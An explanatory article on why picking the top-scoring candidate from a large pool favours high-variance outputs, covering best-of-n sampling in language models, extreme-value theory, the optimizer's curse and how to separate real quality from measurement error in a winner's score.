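# How selecting the maximum among many candidates favours high-variance outputs

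## What does it mean for picking the best to reward variance?

Many procedures in artificial intelligence and elsewhere produce a number of candidates, score each one, and keep only the one with the highest score. A chatbot can draft sixteen answers to a question and return the one that a scoring program rates highest. A laboratory can train a hundred versions of a game-playing system and keep the top performer. The candidates may be outputs, such as answers, proofs or pieces of code. They may also be policies, meaning rules that fix what a system does in each situation, or agents, meaning systems that act over many steps towards a goal.

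The highest score in a large group depends on how widely the scores spread as well as on their average. A group of candidates with a poor average and a wide spread can therefore produce the winner more often than a group that is better on average but more uniform. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which competing firms draw their performance from distributions with different averages and spreads. As the number of competitors grows towards infinity, the top performer is likely to be the firm with the widest spread, whatever its average, so finishing first is weak evidence that a firm is good.

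### Averages, spreads and scores

The mean of a set of numbers is their ordinary average. The variance measures their spread and is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it is easier to picture because it has the same units as the numbers.

Many quantities roughly follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The high end of the curve is its upper tail, and the maximum of a large sample comes from there. A larger standard deviation widens the curve and makes values far above the mean much more common. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value above 3 occurs about once in 740 draws. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same, it occurs about once in 15.

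A candidate's score is the number by which the selector ranks it. Its true value is what the selector wants, and the two can differ. For an output, the true value is its real quality. For a policy or agent, it is usually average future performance, but other measures are possible, and the choice can change which candidate is best. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) illustrates this with a dice game. The player rolls one die repeatedly, adding each result to a total, and may stop at any time, but a 4 wipes out the total. A strategy is a target total at which to stop. Stopping at 17 or 18 gives the highest mean score, and stopping at 11 gives the highest median, or middle result. Stopping at 42 gives the highest score that one game in ten will reach. "The best strategy" is therefore ambiguous until the measure is specified. For a policy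 that will run many times, with gains and losses that add up, the mean is the natural standard.

### Ninety steady agents and ten gamblers

Suppose a selector has 100 agents. Ninety are steady and earn 1 on every run. The other ten are gamblers, which on each run earn 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise lose 2. A gambler's mean is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, so every gambler is worse on average than every steady agent. A gambler's standard deviation is about 2.3, while a steady agent's is zero.

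The selector runs each agent once and keeps the top scorer. A single successful gambler beats all ninety steady agents, and the probability that all ten gamblers fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.028. The winner is therefore a gambler about 97% of the time, although gamblers make up a tenth of the pool and have the lowest average score. The selected agent then scores about −0.46 per run on average, compared with 0.85 for an agent drawn at random.

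Now suppose the selector runs each agent 20 times and ranks the agents by their averages. A gambler that wins k of its 20 runs has an average of (3k − 2(20 − k))/20 = (k − 8)/4. To beat a steady agent, it needs an average above 1, which takes at least 13 wins, and the expected number is 6. A single gambler has about a 0.13% chance of doing this, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 1.3%.

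| Runs per agent | Wins a gambler needs to beat the steady agents | Chance that at least one gambler does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 4 | 27% |
| 10 | 7 | 10% |
| 20 | 13 | 1.3% |

The gamblers are the same throughout the table, but their averages spread less as the number of runs grows. The standard deviation of an average over m independent runs is the single-run standard deviation divided by the square root of m. After 20 runs it has fallen from 2.3 to about 0.5, so the steady agents' score of 1 is nearly three standard deviations above the gamblers' mean.

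The example is biased toward its conclusion because its high-variance agents are also bad. If each gambler won with probability 0.7, its mean would be 1.5, and a selector who picked one after a single run would have chosen well. Picking a high-variance winner is a mistake only when the variation that made it win is unrelated to what the selector wants.

### Where the spread comes from

Some of the spread in a set of scores is quality spread, meaning differences in true value between candidates. Selection can use this spread, and more of it may even help. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model keeps rewriting programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. One explanation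 they offer is that the weaker model generally produces worse ideas but "does add variance", and the search keeps only the good ideas.

Measurement error is the difference between a candidate's score and its true value. To isolate it, a researcher has to score the same candidates again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) did this with Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which one language model judges the answers of others. Rerunning the judge unchanged moved the overall score by only about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. The errors largely cancel over a whole benchmark, but not for someone who relies on single verdicts to choose one answer. Favourable errors also help a candidate win, so the winner's score overstates its true value on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) identifies this effect with the optimizer's curse.

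Run-to-run variation is a separate kind of variation, in which the same unchanged policy or agent gets different results each time someone runs it. These results can differ widely. *When Elo Lies* (2026) rated language models on programming contests using the Elo scale familiar from chess. On identical problems, MiniMax-M2 scored 1832, then 1503, then 1483, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They ran each configuration ten times, and the gap between its best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not remove the differences.

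The gambler that scored 3 in a lucky run did earn 3, but the selector makes an error when it takes that score as an estimate of the gambler's average, which is −0.5. Run-to-run variation then becomes measurement error, 3.5 in this case, and the typical error is larger when the estimate uses fewer runs. In Goschin and colleagues' more formal terms, each individual's score is a draw from that individual's own distribution. The selector sees the draw and has to estimate the distribution from it.

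Rerunning a test can't remove all the noise in a model's score, because the questions are themselves a sample. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question and a part that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over reruns reduces only the first part. Suppose two models each give the same answers on every run, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. A fresh set of 100 questions could easily shift either score by 5, so the lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better, and a thousand reruns on the same questions would not make it any stronger. In typical comparisons between models, though, Wang found that more of the variance comes from differing answers than from the choice of questions, so reruns can still remove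 much of the noise.

Sometimes the noise is small. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, repeated full agent runs three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. Rescoring fixed recordings of the agents' behaviour gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Neither source of noise changed the ranking. Whether noise determines a selection depends on how large it is relative to the real gaps between candidates, which has to be measured in each case.

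*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) distinguishes how much results vary when a researcher repeats the training from how much they vary when one finished policy runs repeatedly. Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce policies of unequal skill, even if only the random seed differs. That difference persists, so a selector who keeps the better policy has gained something. A high score from a lucky run of a finished policy does not make its later runs any better.

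### Keeping an output and keeping a policy

In a variation on the earlier example, each of the 100 agents produces one design for a machine part, the score measures the design's quality without error, and the selector needs one design. The gamblers now help, because the selector gets a design worth 3 whenever at least one of them succeeds. The average result is about 2.94, compared with 1 from the steady agents alone. The pool, the scores and the winner are the same as before, but the winner would be worth −0.46 a run if the selector needed an agent that must perform again.

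Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, built a method around this difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, seeks a policy with a high average reward because the policy will be used repeatedly. Their system continues training a language model on a single scientific problem and returns the best solution it finds. "We do not care about the average performance", they write, and a policy may have a very low expected reward as long as it beats the existing record once. On one task, writing a program for a graphics chip, the system produced many slower programs and one that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

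Luck carries over in this way only if it improved the output itself, not just its score. A program that passes because the tests missed its bug is still a bad program, however long it is kept. Selecting an output removes the problem of run-to-run variation but not the problem of measurement error.

AlphaEvolve can work both on problems that need only one good result and on problems that need a program to perform consistently. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program in the population gets a time budget, say 100 seconds, to look for a mathematical object, and its score is that of the best object it finds. It doesn't matter whether the program could ever find another. In generalizer mode, the system has to write a program that solves the problem for any size n, and the evaluator scores it across a range of sizes, so a program that does well at one size by accident is no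 use.

### Where selection of this kind happens

The simplest case is best-of-n, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as drawing n responses from a model and returning the one with the highest predicted reward. The prediction comes from a reward model, which developers train to score outputs as a stand-in for human judgement or correctness. Laboratories use best-of-n to improve the results of a finished model. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten trials, and 82% in a "high compute" setting. According to R&D World, the company got the higher score by sampling several software patches for each task, discarding those that broke visible tests, and using a scoring model to select one of the remaining patches as the output.

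Picking the best of just three samples can change a ranking. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested video generators on 40 laboratory procedures. MiniMax H3, the leader on single samples, rose only from 55.3 to 57.8 when the testers kept the best of three. Seedance 2.0 and Wan 3.0 gained 14.0 and 11.1 points, and both overtook it. Some of these gains may be scoring error, since the testers used the same score to choose the videos and to grade them.

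Program search repeats the selection over many rounds. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lists several such systems, including FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which show high-scoring programs to a language model and have it write variants. Population-based training applies a similar loop to models, training many in parallel and replacing the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones. The models that survive have to perform well again in later rounds.

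*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) describes an evolutionary search over pipelines of small language models that write and repair code. The search scored each pipeline once per generation on 25 problems, so solving one more problem by luck raised a pipeline's score by four percentage points. The best pipeline solved 106 of 164 problems in a single full test but averaged 98.2 over five such tests. McAndrews concludes that scoring each pipeline only once selects "lucky genomes". This is plausible, but the drop is only partial evidence for it, because a plain model that no search had selected fell by a similar proportion, from 82 to 76.6.

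Choosing which agent to deploy is also a selection, often based on little data. Bjarnason and colleagues note that benchmark scores guide such decisions and that most papers report a single run per task. Even an accurate mean success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had a strong agent attempt each of a set of desktop tasks ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on only about 36%. A user can get close to the higher figure by checking ten attempts and keeping a good one, but has to plan around the lower figure if the same task must be done correctly every time.

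## How large must the pool be before a wide spread beats a better average?

A wide spread helps more as the pool grows. A better average usually matters more when there are only two candidates, but a wider spread often matters more when there are a million. The distribution of the maximum determines the pool size at which a wider spread starts to matter more than a better average.

### The distribution of the maximum

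Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. The highest of n scores is at most x only if all n scores are at most x. If the scores are independent draws from one distribution, this has probability F(x)^n. For example, if 99% of single scores fall below some level, the best of 100 stays below it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the best of 500 does so with probability of about 0.7%.

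The density of the maximum is the derivative of F(x)^n, which is nF(x)^(n−1) times the density of a single score. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) uses this result to describe best-of-n. Selection multiplies the frequency of an output with score x by nF(x)^(n−1). With n = 10, this factor is about 0.02 for an output at the median and about 9 for one at the 99th percentile. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) uses the same factor as a weight when training a model for best-of-n, so average outputs have almost no influence.

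If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum of n draws is μ + σE(n), where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Because E(n) grows with n, a larger pool increases the contribution of the spread but not that of the mean. E(n) has no simple general formula, but numerical integration gives it to any accuracy.

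Textbooks often approximate E(n) by √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Draws, n | Expected maximum, E(n) | √(2 ln n) | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |

The approximation improves slowly and is still 8% too high at a million draws, but it correctly shows that each tenfold increase in draws adds less to the expected maximum. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.7.

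A theorem in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, leads to a closer estimate. If rewards are normal, the expected gain from selection is at most σ√(2K), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a selection rule shifts a model's outputs from their original distribution. For best-of-n, K equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With σ = 1, the expected gain is at most 0.62 for two draws and 2.69 for 100. This bound is within about 10% of the exact value in every row of the table.

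### Why added spread cannot lower the expected maximum

If a selector adds independent random noise with an average of zero to each candidate's score, the expected scores don't change, but the expected maximum rises or stays the same.

The reason is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average input. The maximum of several numbers is a convex function of them, so the expected maximum of the new scores is at least the maximum of their expected values, which is the old maximum.

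Random variation with a mean of zero raises the expected maximum only if it can affect which candidate scores highest. Suppose two candidates are tied at 0, and a separate fair coin toss for each adds 1 to its score or subtracts 1. The higher score is then 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so the expected maximum rises from 0 to 0.5. If one candidate starts 3 points ahead, the tosses cannot change the order, and the expected maximum stays the same.

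De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, call this gain the selection premium. They prove that it is never negative and is largest when the candidates are tied. If the random amounts never exceed b in size, the premium disappears once the leader is more than 2b ahead.

Increasing the standard deviation of a normal distribution is equivalent to adding variation of this kind, so a wider normal distribution with the same mean has a higher expected maximum for every n above 1. The remaining question is how large a drop in the mean the extra spread can offset.

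### Steady and variable candidates

Suppose a selector can draw from two classes of candidate, both with normally distributed scores. Steady candidates have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while variable candidates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Score above | Steady candidates | Variable candidates | Variable relative to steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 11 | 0.57 times as common |
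| 3 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 | equally common |
| 4 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 261 | 2.8 times |
| 6 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 110 times |

A score of 3 is two standard deviations above the mean in both classes, so scores that high are equally rare in each. The steady class is more likely to exceed any lower score, but above 3 the variable class is more likely to, and the ratio of its chance to the steady class's climbs steeply because the upper tail of a normal distribution falls off faster and faster.

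The expected maximum of n steady candidates is 1 + E(n), and that of n variable candidates is 1.5E(n). The two are equal when E(n) = 2, at about 27 draws from each class. With 10 draws from each, the steady class leads 2.54 to 2.31. With 100, the variable class leads 3.76 to 3.51, and with 1,000 it leads 4.86 to 4.24.

The same calculation works for any two normal classes of equal size. The expected maxima cross when E(n) equals the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations. Because E(n) grows slowly, a small change in this ratio greatly changes the pool size at which they cross.

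| Difference in means ÷ difference in standard deviations | Draws from each class at the crossover | Estimate using √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 27 | 7 |
| 3 | about 440 | 90 |
| 4 | about 18,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 2 million | 270,000 |

The last column uses a formula from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They study how correct and incorrect answers to a question compete, and estimate the crossover by approximating E(n) as √(2 ln n). This gives n = exp(r²/2), where r is the ratio in the first column. They describe the result as a leading-order estimate. For the steady and variable classes, it gives 7 draws, about a quarter of the true figure, because √(2 ln n) is too high for small n and the exponential magnifies the error.

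In practice, when the pool is small, the class with the better average gives the higher expected maximum unless the averages are nearly equal or the spreads are very different. If a chatbot drafts 16 answers with one of two models, this holds as long as the better model's lead in the mean exceeds E(16) = 1.77 times the other's lead in standard deviation. For a search that evaluates millions of programs, E(n) is around 5, so a wider spread can make up for a much larger deficit in the mean.

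### When variable candidates are rare

The two classes have been equal in size so far. If the variable class makes up only 1% of the pool, it still supplies about half (53%) of the scores above 6, because a draw from it is 110 times as likely to score that high as a draw from the other class. But a score above 6 turns up only about once in 1.7 million draws from this pool.

Faria and Smith study mixtures of two normal distributions in general. When n is very large, the maximum of such a mixture behaves as though it came from the wider distribution alone, with a sample size of n multiplied by that distribution's share of the pool. Even in a pool of a million, the expected maximum of the 10,000 variable candidates is about 5.78, slightly below the figure of about 5.86 for the 990,000 steady ones.

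In a pool of 1,000, the variable class wins roughly 3% of the time, about three times its share. Selection therefore favours it, but a selector would rarely notice. The gamblers in the earlier example won far more often, mainly because each had a 30% chance of beating every steady agent. How strongly selection favours variance depends on how often the variable candidates reach the level of the best of the others.

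### The three limits of extreme-value theory

Some distributions have maxima that grow much faster with pool size than the normal distribution's, and others have maxima that stop growing. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, sorts these patterns of growth into three types.

The central result of extreme value theory is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Let M be the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. As n grows, M usually drifts upwards or approaches a ceiling, so to see a stable shape one has to rescale it by subtracting a number b and dividing by a positive number a, both of which may depend on n. Under the theorem, if (M − b)/a converges to a limiting distribution that is not a single fixed value, that distribution belongs to one of three families.

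| Limit | Probability of a value up to x | Upper tail of single scores | Example | Behaviour of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | Usually unlimited, but thinner than any power law | Normal | Grows roughly like σ√(2 ln n) |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)), for x > 0 | Falls off as a power of the score | Pareto | Grows like n^(1/α) |
| Weibull | exp(−(−x)^α), for x < 0 | Ends at a ceiling | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Approaches the ceiling |

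The Pareto distribution, often used for incomes, shows how such a limit arises. For x above 1, a single draw exceeds x with probability x^(−α). The maximum of n draws is therefore at most n^(1/α) × x with probability (1 − x^(−α)/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−x^(−α)), which is the Fréchet distribution. With α = 2, a hundred times as many draws make the typical maximum ten times as large. By comparison, increasing the number of standard normal draws from 100 to 10,000 raises the expected maximum only from 2.51 to 3.85.

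Comparing standard deviations is enough to predict which class will eventually supply the winner only when the distributions have the same general shape, as in the normal example. As the pool grows, a class with a Pareto tail will eventually supply the winner against any normal class, regardless of their means and standard deviations. If the heavy tail comes from scoring error rather than quality, the highest scores may be mostly error. If both classes' scores have ceilings, the class with the higher ceiling eventually supplies the winner, even if its scores have a lower mean and a smaller standard deviation.

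The theorem describes very large samples, but best-of-n often uses small ones. For standard normal scores, the usual Gumbel approximation has scale a = 1/√(2 ln n) and location b = √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)). Its mean, b + 0.577a, is 1.63 for 10 draws, 2.56 for 100 and 3.27 for 1,000, which is 6%, 2% and 1% above the exact values. The term subtracted in b removes most of the error that would come from using √(2 ln n) alone.

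Faria and Smith compared the whole distribution with simulated maxima, using 10,000 trials per sample size, and found good agreement from about 32 draws. Yano and colleagues report an average deviation of 3–4% at 32 draws for normal scores. They developed a rule that stops sampling when further draws are likely to do harm, but never before the 32nd draw.

The Gumbel formula agrees with the exact distribution of the maximum near the middle, but not for rare events. For 100 standard normal draws, it gives a chance of about 1 in 650 that the maximum exceeds 4.5, while the true chance is about 1 in 2,900. If F is known, calculating the chance of an exceptional score directly from F(x)^n avoids this error.

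### How skew, ceilings and ties remove the advantage

Variance measures spread in both directions, but only the spread above the mean helps a candidate win. Suppose a candidate scores 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −4.5 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.5, the same as for the variable class above, yet its score can never exceed 0.5. If the signs are reversed, the candidate scores −0.5 with probability 0.9 and 4.5 with probability 0.1. The mean and standard deviation are unchanged, but the best of ten draws is now 4.5 about 65% of the time.

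The first of these candidates has a larger standard deviation than a standard normal distribution with the same mean, but its expected maximum over ten draws is 0.5, compared with 1.54 for the normal distribution. This is consistent with Jensen's inequality, which applies when zero-average variation is added to existing scores. Adding such variation to the standard normal distribution cannot produce this candidate's distribution.

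A hard ceiling on the score has a similar effect. If the scoring program records every score above 3 as 3, the variable class loses the advantage it gained from scores of 4 and 6. Equal proportions of the steady and variable classes then reach the maximum. In a large pool with equal numbers of each, many candidates tie for first place, and a selector who breaks ties at random picks a variable candidate half the time. With the ceiling at 2, a larger share of the steady class reaches it, and steady candidates win about 64% of selections.

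Under pass-or-fail scoring, no pool is large enough for a wide spread to beat a better average. If a candidate passes with probability p, at least one of n candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a given n, this depends only on p, which is also the mean score, so the class with the higher pass rate is ahead at every pool size. The variance is p(1 − p), so it cannot change independently of the mean. A variable model therefore has no advantage on a pass-or-fail programming task unless its variation also makes it pass more often.

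An upper limit on scores does not always create ties. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that the choice made by best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. For example, if an unlimited scale is squeezed smoothly into the range from 0 to 1, the variable class wins just as often, although its margin over the steady class is tiny on the new scale. A hard ceiling, however, erases the order among the best candidates by giving them the same score.

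Taking the logarithm of Pareto-distributed scores doesn't change which candidate is selected, but it turns the power-law tail into an exponential one and changes the limiting distribution of the maximum from Fréchet to Gumbel. The shape of the tail therefore depends partly on the scale used for the scores. The expected maximum and the gain from drawing more candidates are meaningful only if that scale is meaningful.

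### What the upper tails of reward scores look like

Reward scores often have an irregular distribution overall but a fairly regular upper tail. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examined this in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They took two partly written solutions to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, complete each one 5,000 times. A reward model scored the completions.

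For two partial solutions, a normal distribution fitted to all the scores gave R² values of 0.985 and 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For the top 20% of scores, a normal tail gave 0.996 and 0.999. In nine more partial solutions, the scores were also skewed or had several peaks, but their upper ends followed a normal curve. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because all eleven cases came from one small model and one reward model. R² is also a lenient test here because it compares two sorted lists, which tend to rise together anyway.

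Other measurements confirm the irregularity. Faria and Smith scored 1,024 answers to each of nine school mathematics questions and found two overlapping normal humps. They suspect that the humps arise because developers train reward models to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Yano and colleagues measured skewness, which is negative when the lower tail is longer than the upper one. They used six reward models and treated correct and incorrect answers separately, which gave twelve distributions for each combination of question set and answering model. For school mathematics questions answered by Llama-3-8B, eleven of the twelve had negative skewness, mostly close to −1. For harder problems answered by an older model, Pythia-12B, the values were closer to zero, between −0.41 and 0.35.

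Yano and colleagues also ran a standard test of fit on the Pythia scores. With one of the reward models, the normal distribution passed for 41% of the sets of correct answers and only 9% of the sets of incorrect ones. Allowing for skew raised these figures to 56% and 41%. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, since a distribution can have a long lower tail and still have a normal upper one. But it makes the standard deviation of all the scores a poor guide to the maximum, because μ + σE(n) will usually predict too high a score when much of the spread lies below the mean.

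Aouad and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the tails of the reward distribution. Their theory assumes that true rewards are normal and predicts that the best gain a reward model can deliver grows like √(ln M), where M is the number of human-style comparisons in its training data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each for best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve fitted the results with an R² of 0.992. A curve proportional to ln M, as expected from an exponential tail, did almost as well at 0.990. The square-root form had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models, so the results are compatible with normal tails but are only weak evidence against slightly heavier ones.

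Estimating the shape of a tail without assuming a family of distributions takes far more data than most users of best-of-n have. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested this on toxicity scores for text from four language models. The tail index describes the shape and is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential-like ones and negative for tails with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, where the estimate used only the 100 highest scores, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 requires at least 1,570 scores from the tail of each distribution.

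The ceiling on the toxicity scores, which ran from 0 to 1, caused another false result. The estimated indices at first lay between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, and the fit improved for all four models. These scores measured toxicity across many prompts rather than reward across many answers to one prompt, but any score with a fixed maximum could produce the same error.

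*Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies how far rewards between 0 and 1 fall below the ceiling of 1. It models the probability of coming within u of the ceiling as roughly u^(1/κ) when u is small. The typical gap between the best of n answers and the ceiling then shrinks like n^(−κ). To estimate κ, one must choose how many of the top scores count as the tail. Using very few makes the estimate noisy, and using too many includes scores from the body of the distribution, where the formula no longer holds.

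Li and colleagues need fewer samples because they assume a normal tail and estimate only its position and width. Their method draws a modest number of answers, takes the mean and variance of the top 10% of scores, and finds the normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, whose top 10% would have the same mean and variance. The predicted maximum of N draws is then μ + σE(N). When the assumption holds, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers sampled and grows only with √(ln N), so a modest sample can be used to predict the maximum of a much larger pool.

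The system used these predictions to decide where to search. With a budget of 500 answers per competition problem, it wrote five openings of 100 tokens (short pieces of text), sampled 50 completions of each and used the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest predicted maximum. Each tail estimate was therefore based on about five scores. Even so, the winning answers to the 30 problems had a total reward of 91.2, compared with 61.5 when the system chose openings by their average score. These totals are the reward model's scores, and a higher total does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

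## When does a top score reflect quality, and when error?

Suppose a selector must choose among three options that are all worth zero. Each option's score is its true value plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution, so every score is unbiased. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so a selector who treats it as the winning option's true value will overestimate that option by 0.85 on average.

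The example comes from the 2006 paper in which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse, and Ben-Haim reprints it in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The overstatement equals E(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so it is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The option with the highest score (the winner) scores at least as high as the option with the highest true value (the best option), and the winner's true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero because the scores are unbiased, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

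The argument requires only that each score be right on average for the option it describes. The errors need not be normal, independent or equally large. The overstatement disappears if the best option always scores highest, so it shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values were −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with standard normal errors.

| Separation, Δ | Average overstatement | Chance that the best option wins |
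|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported much smaller overstatements, such as 0.22 at a separation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them after a reader found an error in their simulation. The old figures match the amount by which the top score exceeds the true value of the best option, rather than the chosen one. At a separation of 1, the corrected figure is 0.32 higher because it includes the average loss from sometimes choosing a worse option.

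*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized product experiments, separates two quantities because they matter to different people. Someone forecasting next year's revenue needs to know how far the winner's score overstates its true value, while someone who only wants the best product cares about the loss from choosing wrongly and can ignore an inflated score if it belongs to the right option.

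The selector can't calculate the exact bias and subtract it, because the bias depends on the unknown gaps between the true values. In general, no unbiased estimator of the highest true value exists. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, credits the proofs to papers from 1968 and 1985 and explains the idea. Suppose option A's true value rises while option B's stays fixed. The higher of the two true values stays flat until A overtakes B, then rises one for one with A, so its graph has a corner. With normally distributed errors, the average of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly and cannot match the corner exactly. A fresh, independent score of the chosen option gives an unbiased estimate of that option's value, which is usually what the selector needs. On average, it underestimates the highest true value, because the chosen option may not be the best.

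Errors that affect all candidates alike inflate the top score less on average. Two plans for developing the same oil field may rely on the same estimate of its oil reserves, and if that estimate is too high, both plans look too good. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to score too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the top score is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always identical, it is too high only 50% of the time, and the average overstatement is zero.

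The winner's curse in auctions has the same cause. Bidders estimate the value of one prize, and the highest bidder is likely to be someone who overestimated it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. It also cites auctions in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made some profit, which fits the growth of E(n). In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids totalled $370 million. This is weaker evidence, since the top bid exceeds the second in any auction. Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than their estimates, so the size of the curse depends partly on their strategy.

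### Splitting the winner's lead into quality and error

In the three-option example, the winner's whole lead is error. Usually the candidates also differ in quality, so part of the lead reflects quality. Suppose each score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations t and e. Scores then have variance t² + e². On average, the fraction t²/(t² + e²) of a candidate's lead over the mean is quality.

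To see why, suppose quality has variance t² = 4 and error has variance e² = 1. A normal variable with variance 4 has the same distribution as the sum of four independent normal variables with variance 1, so the score behaves like a sum of five interchangeable pieces, four from quality and one from error. Given only the total, each piece has the same expected value, so quality accounts for four fifths of the lead on average. This share doesn't change if the candidate also beat all the others, because their scores give no further information about its quality.

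The best of n candidates has an average lead of √(t² + e²) × E(n), which splits as follows:

- quality: t²/√(t² + e²) × E(n)
- error: e²/√(t² + e²) × E(n)

With t = e = 1 and 100 candidates, the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55 above the mean. Half of that is real, so the winner's true value averages 1.77. If the selector scored the winner again with a fresh error, the new score would also average 1.77. The drop from 3.55 to 1.77 is regression to the mean, and it happens even though the candidate has not changed.

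The selection was still worthwhile, since a random candidate has an average true value of 0 on this scale and even error-free scores would have yielded only 2.51. A pool of 1,000 would raise the winner's score to 4.58 and its true value to 2.29. Doubling the standard deviation of the error in the pool of 100 would raise the winner's score to 5.61 but lower its true value to 1.12. A higher top score can therefore reflect either better candidates or worse measurement.

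Breeders use the same calculation. In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the selected parents exceed their population's average in some trait, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genes whose effects parents pass on. If the parents are 10 units above average and the heritability is 0.3, the offspring are 3 units above average. The parents' other 7 units came from good feeding, luck and other causes that the offspring do not inherit. When scores are noisy, t²/(t² + e²) takes the place of heritability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* draws this connection for AI systems that edit themselves and keep the edits that score best.

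Even with a single candidate, error can push a bad candidate's score above the acceptance threshold. The same paper considers a harmful edit with a true effect of −e, where e is the standard deviation of the error. A system that accepts any edit with a positive score will accept this one about 16% of the time. The error in those cases averages 1.53e, so with e = 1, the accepted edit appears to gain 0.53 on average but actually loses 1.

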